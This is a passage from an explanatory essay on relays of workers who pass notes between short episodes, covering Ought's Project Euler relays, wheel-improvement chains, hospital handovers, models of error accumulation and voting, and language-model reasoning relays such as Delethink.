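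Dividing the work more finely also makes the workers more like Zhu's human transistors, so the dividing has to stop before that point if they are to use their judgment. An episode must then be long enough for the hardest remaining piece, however small the others are. If 999 pieces take a minute each to understand and the last takes two days, at least one worker needs more than two days.

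## What happened when people tried it?

In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran relays of ten-minute episodes with programmers. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, built a website for it, though the programmer who proposed the relay game had imagined players passing on their work by email. Each player opened a shared document for notes and an editor for writing and running code, and the site enforced the time limit. Then someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code.

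The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and programming. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are six ways to write 5: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. There are 190,569,291 ways to write 100, so a player has to find a rule for counting them and then program it. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected relays to be substantially slower. A relay ended when a player computed an answer that Project Euler accepted.

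Between September and November, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for 48 hours in total, started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. At the time, Ought reported slightly different totals of 98 users and 281 turns, or about 47 hours.

### Four of the relays

The organisers described four relays in some detail. The times below assume that every player used the full ten minutes.

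| Problem | Turns | Total time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in one line of code |

In Prize Strings, a school gives a prize to every child who is late no more than once and never absent three days in a row. On each day a child is on time, late or absent, and the task is to count the 30-day records that earn a prize. There are about 206 trillion possible records, too many to check one by one. But a program can extend a record by a day using only two facts, whether the child has been late yet and how many days in a row she has just been absent (zero, one or two). It can therefore sort the records into six groups and update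 the count for each group daily. After four days, for example, the six counts add up to 43 prize-winning records out of 81.

The players built quickly on one another's work and had the answer after three turns. Like counting votes, the problem suits a relay because a short summary contains everything that matters from earlier turns. Somebody who took over halfway would need a minute or two to understand the six groups and could then continue with the code.

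The Empty Chairs problem needed more mathematics. Seven people improved the solution step by step but did not finish it. They had 70 minutes in total, less than one person would need for some of these problems, so the relay may have stopped too early.

The third problem involves the blancmange curve, a jagged curve shaped like the pudding. The task is to calculate, to eight decimal places, the area that lies both under the curve and inside a certain circle. After 13 turns, the players' answer was wrong by one unit in the eighth place. Project Euler accepts only the exact digits, so the problem counts as unsolved, even though the answer was accurate enough for practical use. The count of four solved problems therefore slightly understates how well the players did.

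The clearest failure was on Pandigital Step Numbers, which 41 players attempted. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains all ten digits. The task is to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that are both. The players' program kept a row of ten marks to record which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The program therefore treated any number that uses its first digit only once as missing a digit, and didn't count it.

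The organisers thought this bug probably contributed to the failure, and that the code had become too big and the problem too complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. A small test might have revealed it. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210, so if the rest of the program was correct, a player who ran it on ten-digit numbers would have got 0 instead of 1. This test takes a couple of minutes, but a player has to think of it, and most probably assumed the code they inherited worked. The 41 turns add up to more than four times the longest estimate for one person.

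### What the players invented

Nobody told the players how to take notes, but they soon developed habits. They labelled their contributions in square brackets and struck out failed ideas, so that later players could see which parts of the document to skip. When the notes for a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became messy, several players spent their turns cleaning them up and listing next actions. In at least one document, the players wrote a strategy for the whole chain that set aside some turns entirely for organising existing material.

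Ought identified three habits that seemed to help, though it did not claim to have learned much about which strategies are best. The first was to spend part of each turn preparing the next player's turn, such as by restating the problem in simpler words. The second was to write tests for parts of the program. The third was to keep a task list that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that were not yet concrete enough.

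One player later recalled that some documents were easy to follow, so the player could add to the solution so far. Others were ten pages long, recorded everything anyone had tried, and gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes, as the reading speeds in the previous section would suggest, leaving no time even to rephrase anything for the next person.

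The same player made the most progress when the notes named a definite next step. One problem, for example, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A competent programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing the problem, but an earlier player had to read the whole problem to realise that the test was needed. Finding a bug was much harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and somebody else's code.

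The organisers wanted software that let a player hide most of the document and show the next person only the relevant part. They also found it useful to decide exactly what a subtask should return before handing it over. A player told to "look into primes" has to guess when she has finished. If she is told to "write a function that takes a number and returns yes if it is prime", she can start immediately, and the player after her can use the result without reading how it works.

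### Why nobody drew a firm conclusion

The relays succeeded on four of 40 problems, but most were too short for this to show that the method fails 90% of the time. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and the average is about an hour without the 41-player chain. Fifteen problems got no more than 50 minutes each. Even a relay that lost nothing between turns would have failed on many problems that take one person up to 90 minutes.

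The experiment also had no group of people who solved the same problems alone. The range of 20 to 90 minutes was the organisers' estimate. Ought noted that skill at Project Euler varied so much that some participants couldn't have solved the problems even without interruptions. Some chains may therefore have failed because of the participants' skill rather than the note-passing.

Inexperience made things worse. According to Ought, players usually needed several turns to accept that the group does better if each person makes a small contribution and leaves things tidy. Most didn't get that many, since the 98 users averaged fewer than three turns each and a few keen players did much of the work. The players were also mostly strangers and couldn't know whether the code they inherited was sound.

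The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than one person working in the usual way. They said they could conclude little about the larger question of whether people can split up hard thinking, because the trouble might have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. They tried fixed teams next, and later decided not to continue with relays for the time being.

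That caution seems right for the experiment as a whole. But a lack of time is a less likely explanation for the 41-player chain, which had plenty of time and still failed. It is only one chain, but it suggests that after a certain point more turns may add little if each new player mainly reads and patches code with a mistake nobody has found.

The results are probably too pessimistic for a relay of copies of one person. If the long thinker can solve Project Euler problems, all her copies can too, and they would have agreed on a way of taking notes before they started. But a copy would still take time to read ten pages, and she might overlook the same faulty line as the copy who wrote it.

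### What a better test would measure

The most useful number would be the slowdown, which is a relay's total working time divided by the time one person needs for the same problem. If people working alone take a median of 60 minutes and relays take a median of 40 ten-minute turns, the slowdown is 400/60, or about 6.7. Christiano would accept a slowdown of that size, but relays might never finish some problems, so experimenters also have to count how many remain unsolved after a generous limit.

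To measure this properly, the experimenters would have to fix the limit in advance and run every relay until it succeeds or reaches the limit. They would choose players who have already solved similar problems alone, let them practise in fixed teams, and then randomly assign problems to relays or individuals. They would also have to count each unsolved problem as taking longer than the limit, because otherwise the average would exclude difficult problems and make the relays look faster than they are.

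Two more groups would help to explain any slowdown. People in the first group would work alone in ten-minute turns, a day apart, with their own notes. They would be interrupted but keep their memories, so comparing them with the relays would isolate the effect of losing a worker's memory. People in the second group would each spend ten minutes on the problem from the beginning, with no notes. If a set of 40 such attempts produces a solution as often as a relay of 40 turns, the notes aren't helping, and the relay works only because it gives many people a chance to be lucky.

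In *How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*, Vélez, Christian and colleagues (2023) compare groups of people to networks of computers, which can do more than a single machine but also lose messages and fall out of sync. They propose that thinking together makes sense when the added computing power outweighs the problems it causes. A relay is no faster than one person, but it can work on a problem for longer than any single worker can. Comparing it with the separate ten-minute attempts would measure this gain, and comparing it with the people who work without a break would measure what is lost by dividing the work.

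The test should also vary the length of the turns and the length of the notes independently. Players in Ought's relays had little time and could inherit a document of any length, so either could have caused a failure. At about the same time, Ought ran experiments in which participants used trees of questions to answer reading-comprehension questions from an American college entrance exam. It first gave them 90 seconds for each piece of work, but this made people frantic and possibly made the task harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting the input and output of each piece, for example to 400 characters. A relay could use the same rule. If players may think for an hour but inherit only 400 characters, any loss comes from the short note rather than from rushing.

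Those tree experiments also gave a rough idea of the slowdown. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours of divided work, which is at least six times as long.

A convincing test would be fairly large but feasible. If 60 players each took one turn on each of 20 problems, there would be at most 1,200 turns, taking 200 hours. Having five people try each problem alone would add another 100 hours, if they took an hour on average. The total, not counting the two extra groups, is about six times the work that went into Ought's experiment.

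Even this test would check only whether the relay performs as well as one person. To test whether it faithfully emulates that person, the experimenters would have to compare a relay of her copies with the same person working without a break, and people can't be copied. They also can't give one person the same problem twice, because she would remember it.

### Chains that improved a wheel

Psychologists who study how culture develops have run many experiments in which one person passes a piece of work to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of these experiments, mentions chains of people who made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements accumulate more easily when people can teach or talk to one another, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. The review also cites evidence that people don't need to understand why a change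 helps, as long as they copy what succeeded.

Derex and colleagues ran an experiment in Lille with 140 students in 28 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a four-spoked wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. The student chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter set up the real wheel, and the student saw its speed. The next student in the chain inherited the last two arrangements and their speeds. In half of the chains, students also passed on a written theory.

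In the 14 chains without theories, the first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds on average to reach the end, and the fifth students' took under 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken a little over 23 seconds, so most of the improvement possible after the first student had happened by the fifth.

Two things determine the wheel's speed. It is easier to spin if the weights are close to the hub, but it starts better if the top and right-hand weights are further out, so the best wheel is a compromise. After her attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Guessing would give 3.3 correct answers on average. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5, so by this measure the students' understanding had not improved, even though the wheels had.

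In the other 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of up to 340 characters for the next student. These chains improved about as fast as the others. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Fifteen read that the weights should be near the hub, 17 read about moving the top and right weights outwards, and 18 received an irrelevant theory.

A correct but incomplete theory changed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than the others on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the position of the weights' centre. Students who inherited a theory about the centre's position showed the opposite pattern. The theories seem to have caused these gaps by narrowing the range of wheels students tried, because students without a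 theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap as the first group.

This did not make the wheels worse overall, because the students' gains on one principle offset their losses on the other. With a hundred principles instead of two, a confident note about one of them could do much more harm. A relay's workers should therefore keep results separate from explanations, and perhaps list the untested explanations.

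They could also keep track of several explanations at once. Vélez and colleagues describe how a large population can do this even if each person holds only one hypothesis. Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 believe A, 300 believe B and 100 believe C, and then a new fact rules out A. Each newcomer asks people at random until she finds somebody whose belief fits the fact, and adopts that belief. About three quarters of the newcomers will end up with B and a quarter with C, which are the proportions given by the rules of probability. A single relay has no population to hold the alternatives, so its note has to list them and indicate roughly how likely each one is.

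The evidence that the wheels improved is stronger than the evidence that people improved them without understanding them. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains of five, and the wheels again became faster. They also scored the written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

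Their evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Everyone after the first generation could read the previous person's theory, so the theories may have improved partly because people copied good ones. The wheels and theories may also both have improved simply because the chains had gone on longer.

In the Gothenburg study, a newcomer's first wheel was usually slightly slower than her predecessor's last one. Högberg and colleagues think that people began by exploring for themselves and ignored what they had inherited, which would have used up one of their five attempts. The fifth person in each chain also wrote worse theories than the fourth, probably because she knew that nobody would read hers.

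The wheel task differs from a long thinker's work in several ways. After every attempt, a student saw a number from which she could tell whether her change had helped, and she could go back if it hadn't. Project Euler players got no such signal until they had a complete answer, which may largely explain why the wheels kept improving while 41 programmers got stuck. Four weight positions describe the wheel completely, so a note could include the whole design. The students had no time limit. They were also different people, and copies of one person would probably explore less widely because they share the same first guesses.

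Most importantly, no one in Lille had 25 attempts alone. A chain of five students made better wheels than the first student did in five attempts, but one student with 25 attempts might have matched or easily beaten them. The experiment shows that a chain can improve on its first worker's results, but not how it compares with one long thinker.

Copying what works also depends on the task staying the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who learns a technique without the reason for it may be unable to adapt it when the materials or surroundings change. If the experimenters had replaced the track with a steeper one, the old arrangements might still have been a good starting point. But a research task changes as the work proceeds, and a worker who inherits the instruction "leave out the fifth cause" without the reason won't know whether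 to keep following it when the fifth cause loses its funding.

### Handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift, usually with a written summary and a conversation. Poor handovers are dangerous, and American and Canadian researchers developed a programme called I-PASS to improve them. The name stands for the five parts of a good handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The departing doctor might say that a girl with asthma needs watching, and that she came in last night and is improving. The doctor would add that somebody should check her oxygen at midnight, and say whom to call if it falls. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points so that the departing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

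Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS in nine hospitals, with 10,740 patient admissions. They counted errors for six months before the programme and six months after it, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or 30%. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the drops came from healthier patients or less careful counting in the second period.

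Conversations in the better handovers averaged 2.5 minutes per patient, barely longer than the 2.4 minutes before. The written notes more often included every element the researchers looked for, such as a list of things to do and a plan for what might go wrong. This suggests that people in a relay can write much more useful notes without writing for longer, if somebody has worked out in advance what the notes should contain.

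The size of the effect is uncertain. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old habits, and the improvement varied widely between hospitals. In three of the nine, the error rate did not change significantly, although handovers improved in all nine. Two others had started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions and accounted for nearly two thirds of the total reduction. Without those two, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, or about 13%. Hospitals with unusually bad figures often improve somewhat on their own, so the programme's effect may be smaller than the headline figure.

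The study also can't separate the effect of the note from the effect of the training that came with it. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised in a one-hour simulation, and received feedback from senior colleagues who watched them. A relay could copy the headings of I-PASS in an afternoon, but its workers would need several hours of training to copy the rest. Workers who each have only ten minutes would have to be trained before the relay began.

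The conversation is another difficulty. In a relay, each worker has gone by the time the next one reads her note, so nobody can correct a misreading. The designers could let two workers overlap, but a 2.5-minute conversation at the start and end of each turn would take up half of a worker's ten minutes. In a day-long episode, the same conversations would take up very little of her time. A quicker substitute would be for each worker to begin by writing down what she thinks the note means. Later workers could then spot a misunderstanding, though only after somebody had acted on it.

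Doctors have other advantages that a relay lacks. If a note is unclear, the new doctor can examine the patient and ask how she feels. Doctors also work for hours at a time and often return to the same patients the next day with their memories intact. The most important difference is that they are trying to avoid omissions rather than discover something new. I-PASS is therefore good evidence that structured notes prevent omissions in work where the important facts are known in advance, but weak evidence about research, where they usually aren't.

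Copies of one doctor would need less explanation than colleagues do, but they might skip the read-back because each would assume she understood the others.

People may stop using even a good note format. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, introduced established hospital staff to written handovers based on I-PASS, with a chat message replacing the conversation. The staff reported being highly satisfied, but they seldom used the new tool and stopped when the trial ended. Writing a careful note takes time and mainly benefits someone else. The experimenters in Lille addressed this by paying each student partly for her successor's wheels. Copies of one person would have a more natural reason to write careful notes, since they all want the same problem solved, but a worker with three minutes left and a promising idea would still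 be tempted to spend that time on the idea.

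## Do mistakes build up from one worker to the next?

A note can mislead the next worker as well as leave out information she needs. If one of the donors' notes omits the price of a malaria net, the next worker notices the gap and looks it up. If the note gives the price as $2 when a net really costs $5, she has no reason to check. She calculates that $100,000 buys 50,000 nets instead of 20,000, and her successor uses that figure to rule out deworming. An omission can also make a note false, as when someone shortens "about $2 in 2015, probably more now" to "$2".

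### How fast notes go wrong

Call a note faulty if it contains a mistake that would change the final answer, and sound if it doesn't. Suppose that at each handover a worker spoils a sound note with probability p and repairs a faulty one with probability q. If sₜ is the chance that the note is sound after t handovers, then

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)sₜ + q(1 − sₜ).

If nobody ever repairs a note, q is zero, and a relay that starts with a sound note still has one after t handovers with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. For p = 2% and 41 handovers, that is 0.98⁴¹, or about 44%. At the same error rate, hardly any relay would still have a sound note after the 12,000 episodes of a working year. For half of them to have one, workers could spoil no more than about one note in 17,000.

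Even a modest chance of repair makes a large difference. The share of sound notes then settles where workers repair notes as often as they spoil them, so that ps = q(1 − s), or

s = q/(p + q).

With p = 2% and q = 10%, this is 10/12, or about 83%. The gap between the relay and this level shrinks by 12% at every handover, so the relay is within a percentage point of it after about 22 handovers and stays there however long it runs.

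*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for language models that revise an answer repeatedly and see only the latest version. Over five rounds, the equation's predictions closely matched the results of eight models on eight sets of questions. When the experimenters varied one model's starting accuracy between 0% and 100%, its final accuracy was always the same. If relays behave like this, a brilliant first worker improves the result only when the relay is short.

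In the model, p and q are constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), language models kept a running total, and the experimenters planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes the language models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not. If workers have this weakness, p rises as the record fills with mistakes, and the estimate of 83% is too high.

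The model's more important simplification is that every mistake has the same chance of repair. Suppose instead that half of all new mistakes each have a 20% chance of repair at each handover, and that a worker can't see the other half. The average chance of repair is still 10%. But if the workers are copies of one person, they all miss the same mistakes, which then stay in the note permanently. Such mistakes enter 1% of notes at each handover, so 0.99ᵗ of notes are still free of them after t handovers. After 41 handovers, about 63% of notes are sound instead of 83%, and after 300, fewer than 5% are.

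### Conclusions without their history

Some mistakes are hard to spot because a note usually records conclusions without the doubts and checks behind them. An unconfirmed "$2" from an old web page looks the same as a figure that three people have checked. Similarly, the faulty line that 41 Project Euler players passed on looked like any other line of code.

Ought points out that a worker's mistake can spread if she doesn't tell others how much they can rely on her result. It also describes failures in which nobody makes a visible mistake. One worker might look up the price of the cheapest net, and another might look up how long a net lasts, using a report on an expensive brand. Both figures are correct, but a third worker who divides the price by the lifespan gets a yearly cost that applies to neither net.

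### Reading blurred text in relays

In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) compared relays with people working alone. They gave three kinds of task to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

In the first experiment, groups of six people described a photograph in at most 500 characters, working either in a relay or separately. Each person in a relay started from the best description so far, and five voters decided whether the new version should replace it. Other people rated the relays' final descriptions 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for the best of six separate attempts. The relays' descriptions were longer, which was enough to explain the difference. The votes also partly protected the relays from mistakes, because voters would probably reject a version that made the description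 worse.

Relays that deciphered blurred text had no such votes. Sixteen people took turns trying to read a passage, and each saw the latest guess for every word. The experimenters then took the most common guess for each word in both conditions. On average, relays got 65% of the words right, and people working separately got 62%. With only 12 passages, this difference could easily be due to chance.

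One relay got stuck on a wrong reading of a blurred passage. The passage asked the reader not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things. By the eighth turn, the workers had changed it into an invitation to ask for anything one needed. The sixteenth version was almost the same, and only seven of its 23 words were right. Several people working alone read the passage almost perfectly, so the blur wasn't the main problem. The early guesses made some sense together, and later workers filled the remaining gaps with words that fitted those guesses.

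The workers could mark doubtful words with a star, but ten of the wrong words in the final version had no star. This is only one passage, and on average the relays did no worse than the separate workers. But it shows that the repair rate can fall almost to zero when the mistakes in a note make each other look correct. Little and colleagues suggest starting several relays on the same problem and continuing with the best.

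### Slips and shared blind spots

Whether workers can catch one another's mistakes depends on what causes them. A typing slip is mostly random, so a copy who repeats the work will probably get it right. If the mistake comes from a false belief or a habit of thought, she will probably make it again.

Nobody can measure how often copies of a person make the same mistakes, but researchers have measured this with language models. When two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and there are three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement, up to 97% for two closely related models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so better workers may not solve the problem.

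Polling many models may therefore achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the usual formula for averages, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

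These were different models, mostly from different companies. Copies of one person would have had the same upbringing, so their false beliefs would probably overlap even more. A relay of different people would be safer in this respect, although strangers would need longer notes.

### Voting at every handover

The simplest way to catch random slips is to do the work several times and compare the results. Suppose the donors need a yes-or-no answer, workers spoil 2% of notes and never repair one, and a faulty note always gives the wrong answer. If they run three separate relays of 41 handovers and take a majority vote at the end, they get the right answer about 41% of the time, slightly less often than with one relay, because most of the notes are faulty by then and the majority is usually wrong. If three workers instead do each episode separately and pass on the version at least two agree on,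 the error rate per handover falls to 0.12%, and about 95% of relays end with a sound note. Both methods take three times as much work as a single relay.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each run of a small language model received the current position, the last move and a fixed strategy, then made one move and wrote down the new position for the next run. For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It finished the puzzle without a mistake.

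If each answer is wrong with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the wrong one gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 2% and k = 3, this is 1 in 117,650. A relay of 12,000 episodes would have about a 90% chance of staying sound all year, and would take slightly more than three times the work. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the relay's length, so the total work for s steps grows as s ln s.

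That would largely solve the problem if all mistakes were slips, and in this puzzle most were. In a test of 10,000 steps, two runs of the model never made a mistake on the same step. Even so, one of the million moves took 18 rounds of voting. The system also threw away long or badly formatted answers, because they were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

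Voting backfires when workers are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one. If copies of one person give the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of being right from 40% to 23%. Voting also requires good answers to match. They do in the Hanoi strategy, which allows one correct move at each step, but two good notes about charities will rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves and left the harder job of finding one to future work.

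### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a looser kind of vote, which he called reliability amplification. It is meant for workers who usually behave well but go badly wrong with some small probability ε. Three workers discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each worker then approves any of the three answers they find acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

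The chance that at least two of the three workers go wrong is about 3ε², which is tiny if ε is small. The more likely problem is one bad worker alongside two good ones, and the scheme helps only if the good workers can recognise good answers better than chance. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good and the workers can't tell which, the failure rate stays at 1%. Christiano also assumed that the three have roughly equal abilities, since one very clever bad worker could outwit the other two.

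A series of decisions is harder because three workers may each propose a sensible first step in a different plan. Once the group has taken one of those steps, only the worker who proposed it knows how to continue, and if she goes wrong later, the others can't replace her. Christiano says the workers must therefore develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. The notes in a relay must already let each worker continue the previous worker's plan, so a working relay has part of this solution.

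The discussion leaves workers less time to think. If three workers each write 40 words about their proposals, each spends two of her ten minutes writing and perhaps one more reading and judging the others'. Christiano didn't know whether the scheme could make up for the lost thinking. But he thought that if nothing like it works, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan to build a powerful, trustworthy system from weak workers.

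### Evidence and dependencies in the note

Workers can also make mistakes easier to find by recording how they know each claim. "Net costs $2 (2015 web page, unchecked, 50% sure)" takes about 20 seconds longer to write than the price alone, and the next worker can see at once what to check. The blurred text suggests that workers won't doubt everything they should, but a source remains useful even when the person who recorded it was overconfident.

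Ought suggests a related method that lets workers revise old results. When a result changes, the system marks everything that relied on it as stale, for someone to recheck. If a worker corrects the net price to $5, the calculation of 50,000 nets and the decision to drop deworming both return to the list of open tasks. Without the marks, the worker might correct the price but leave the decision unchanged. Ought hoped this method would help correct errors, but left open exactly how it would do so.

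### When a fresh worker does better

The long thinker may also miss her own mistakes. She may spend months on a mistaken approach because she has already put so much work into it, while a newcomer might see the problem in five minutes.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave language models the same errors both as their own work and as somebody else's. The models often corrected an error in somebody else's work but missed it in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding a word such as "but" or "however" to a model's answer prompted it to correct itself, so the models had the necessary knowledge.

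In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had a model look for them. Reviews in a fresh session, with no record of how the model had produced the work, found only about 27% of the errors and scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. In the original session, the first review scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh score to show a difference, and a second review scored 21.7%. Song also had to exclude one set of results with unreliable records, so this is weak evidence.

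A relay worker doesn't start completely fresh, because she first reads the earlier workers' conclusions. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) showed ten models wrong answers, either as their own earlier replies or as suggestions from the user. Three leading models did 38% worse on mathematics and 40% worse on coding, and performance kept falling as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. If a worker writes a wrong answer in her note, the next worker can therefore become fixated on it too.

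People seem to have the same trouble. When Little and colleagues asked workers to suggest names for companies, the first worker in one relay used "chat" in all five of her names, and the next two workers did the same. Relays produced slightly better names on average, but people working alone produced the best name for four of the six companies.

The relay's advantage therefore depends on keeping some workers away from the old conclusions. One worker in ten could receive only the question and the source material, rederive an important result, and then compare her answer with the note. This would use a tenth of the relay's time and catch early guesses that had misled everyone since, but not mistakes that every copy would make when starting from scratch. It also helps only if the goal is to perform as well as the long thinker, because a faithful emulation has to stay stuck wherever the long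 thinker would have.

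## How much do language models lose when they restart from their own notes?

With language models, experimenters can make the comparison that they can't make with people. Every worker can be an exact copy of the same model, and the experimenters can fix the length of the note. The model can also attempt the same problem again without interruptions, because it keeps no memory of its first attempt. If the relay scores lower than the uninterrupted model over many attempts, the interruptions and the notes must be responsible.

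A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including those it has written. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers a hard problem, often using thousands of tokens, which all take up space in the window.

For every token in the window, the model also computes a large set of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the tokens that follow. It keeps them in a cache to avoid computing them again. The activations for a word depend on everything before it in the window, so "therefore" has different activations after a proof than after a recipe. They also take up far more space than the words. In an example from *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 23,000 tokens of work on a competition problem needed 3.4 gigabytes of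 cache, or about 148 kilobytes for each token of about four letters.

However, a fresh copy of the model that reads the same 23,000 tokens will compute essentially the same activations. A complete transcript is therefore a perfect note for a language model, and nobody can write such a note for a person. A relay of models loses information only because its notes are shorter than the transcript, and the experimenters can choose how long to make them.

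### Passing on the last few pages

The simplest kind of relay needs no written note. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Delethink in *The Markovian Thinker*. The model first writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning. A program then deletes all but the first 100 tokens, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000. The model rereads the problem and what remains, then writes another 4,000 tokens, and the program makes the same cut. From the third episode on, the model sees everything it wrote in the previous episode, but almost nothing older unless it was repeated there. Five episodes produce 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens.

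They trained a small reasoning model, R1-Distill 1.5B, to work like this on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained a second copy to reason for 24,000 tokens without a break. The first copy scored higher than the second on three mathematics competitions and matched or slightly beat it on science and programming questions. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens in total, did 5.5% worse than the first, so the later episodes helped.

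Models that weren't trained for relays also did surprisingly well. Each pair of figures in this table gives the accuracy without interruptions, then the accuracy with the relay. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Programming |
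|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 37.2% | 23.6% → 29.5% | 33.9% → 34.6% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 64.1% | 40.5% → 47.1% | 50.7% → 50.2% | 37.9% → 39.7% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 71.8% | 52.8% → 52.5% | 55.6% → 57.5% | 51.5% → 52.2% |

The relay did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, probably in part because the uninterrupted models had to work with more text in their windows. According to *Slipstream* (2026), models become less accurate as that text grows, even if it still contains everything they need, and researchers have reported drops of 13.9% to 85%. Engineers call this context rot. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models may think better in short windows because most of their early training uses short texts.

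The relays may also have thought for longer. The uninterrupted models stopped at 32,000 tokens, but a model in a relay sees only a short stretch of text and has no sign that it is running out of room. The experimenters suspect this is why accuracy rose by nearly 4% when they applied the relay to the copy they had trained without interruptions. A relay could therefore lose a fair amount at every handover and still beat the uninterrupted model, so the scores show only that the gains were larger than the losses.

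With windows of 8,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models did about equally well whether the program kept the last 7,000 tokens or only the last 1,000, though a larger model, Qwen3 30B, benefited from keeping more. With windows of 2,000 tokens, again keeping 1,000, the R1-Distill models rarely finished and usually scored far below the uninterrupted ones. Since keeping 1,000 tokens had been enough with the larger window, the poor results must have come from the short episodes or the number of handovers. Writing 43,000 tokens takes six episodes with the larger window and 42 with the smaller one.

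Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords because the solver has to keep track of every word already in the grid. Two larger models without relay training solved 7×7 puzzles about as well in relays as without interruptions, but did worse in relays on 14×14 puzzles. A larger grid takes more text to write out, and if one worker leaves a solved word out of its notes, later workers can recover it only by solving the clue again.

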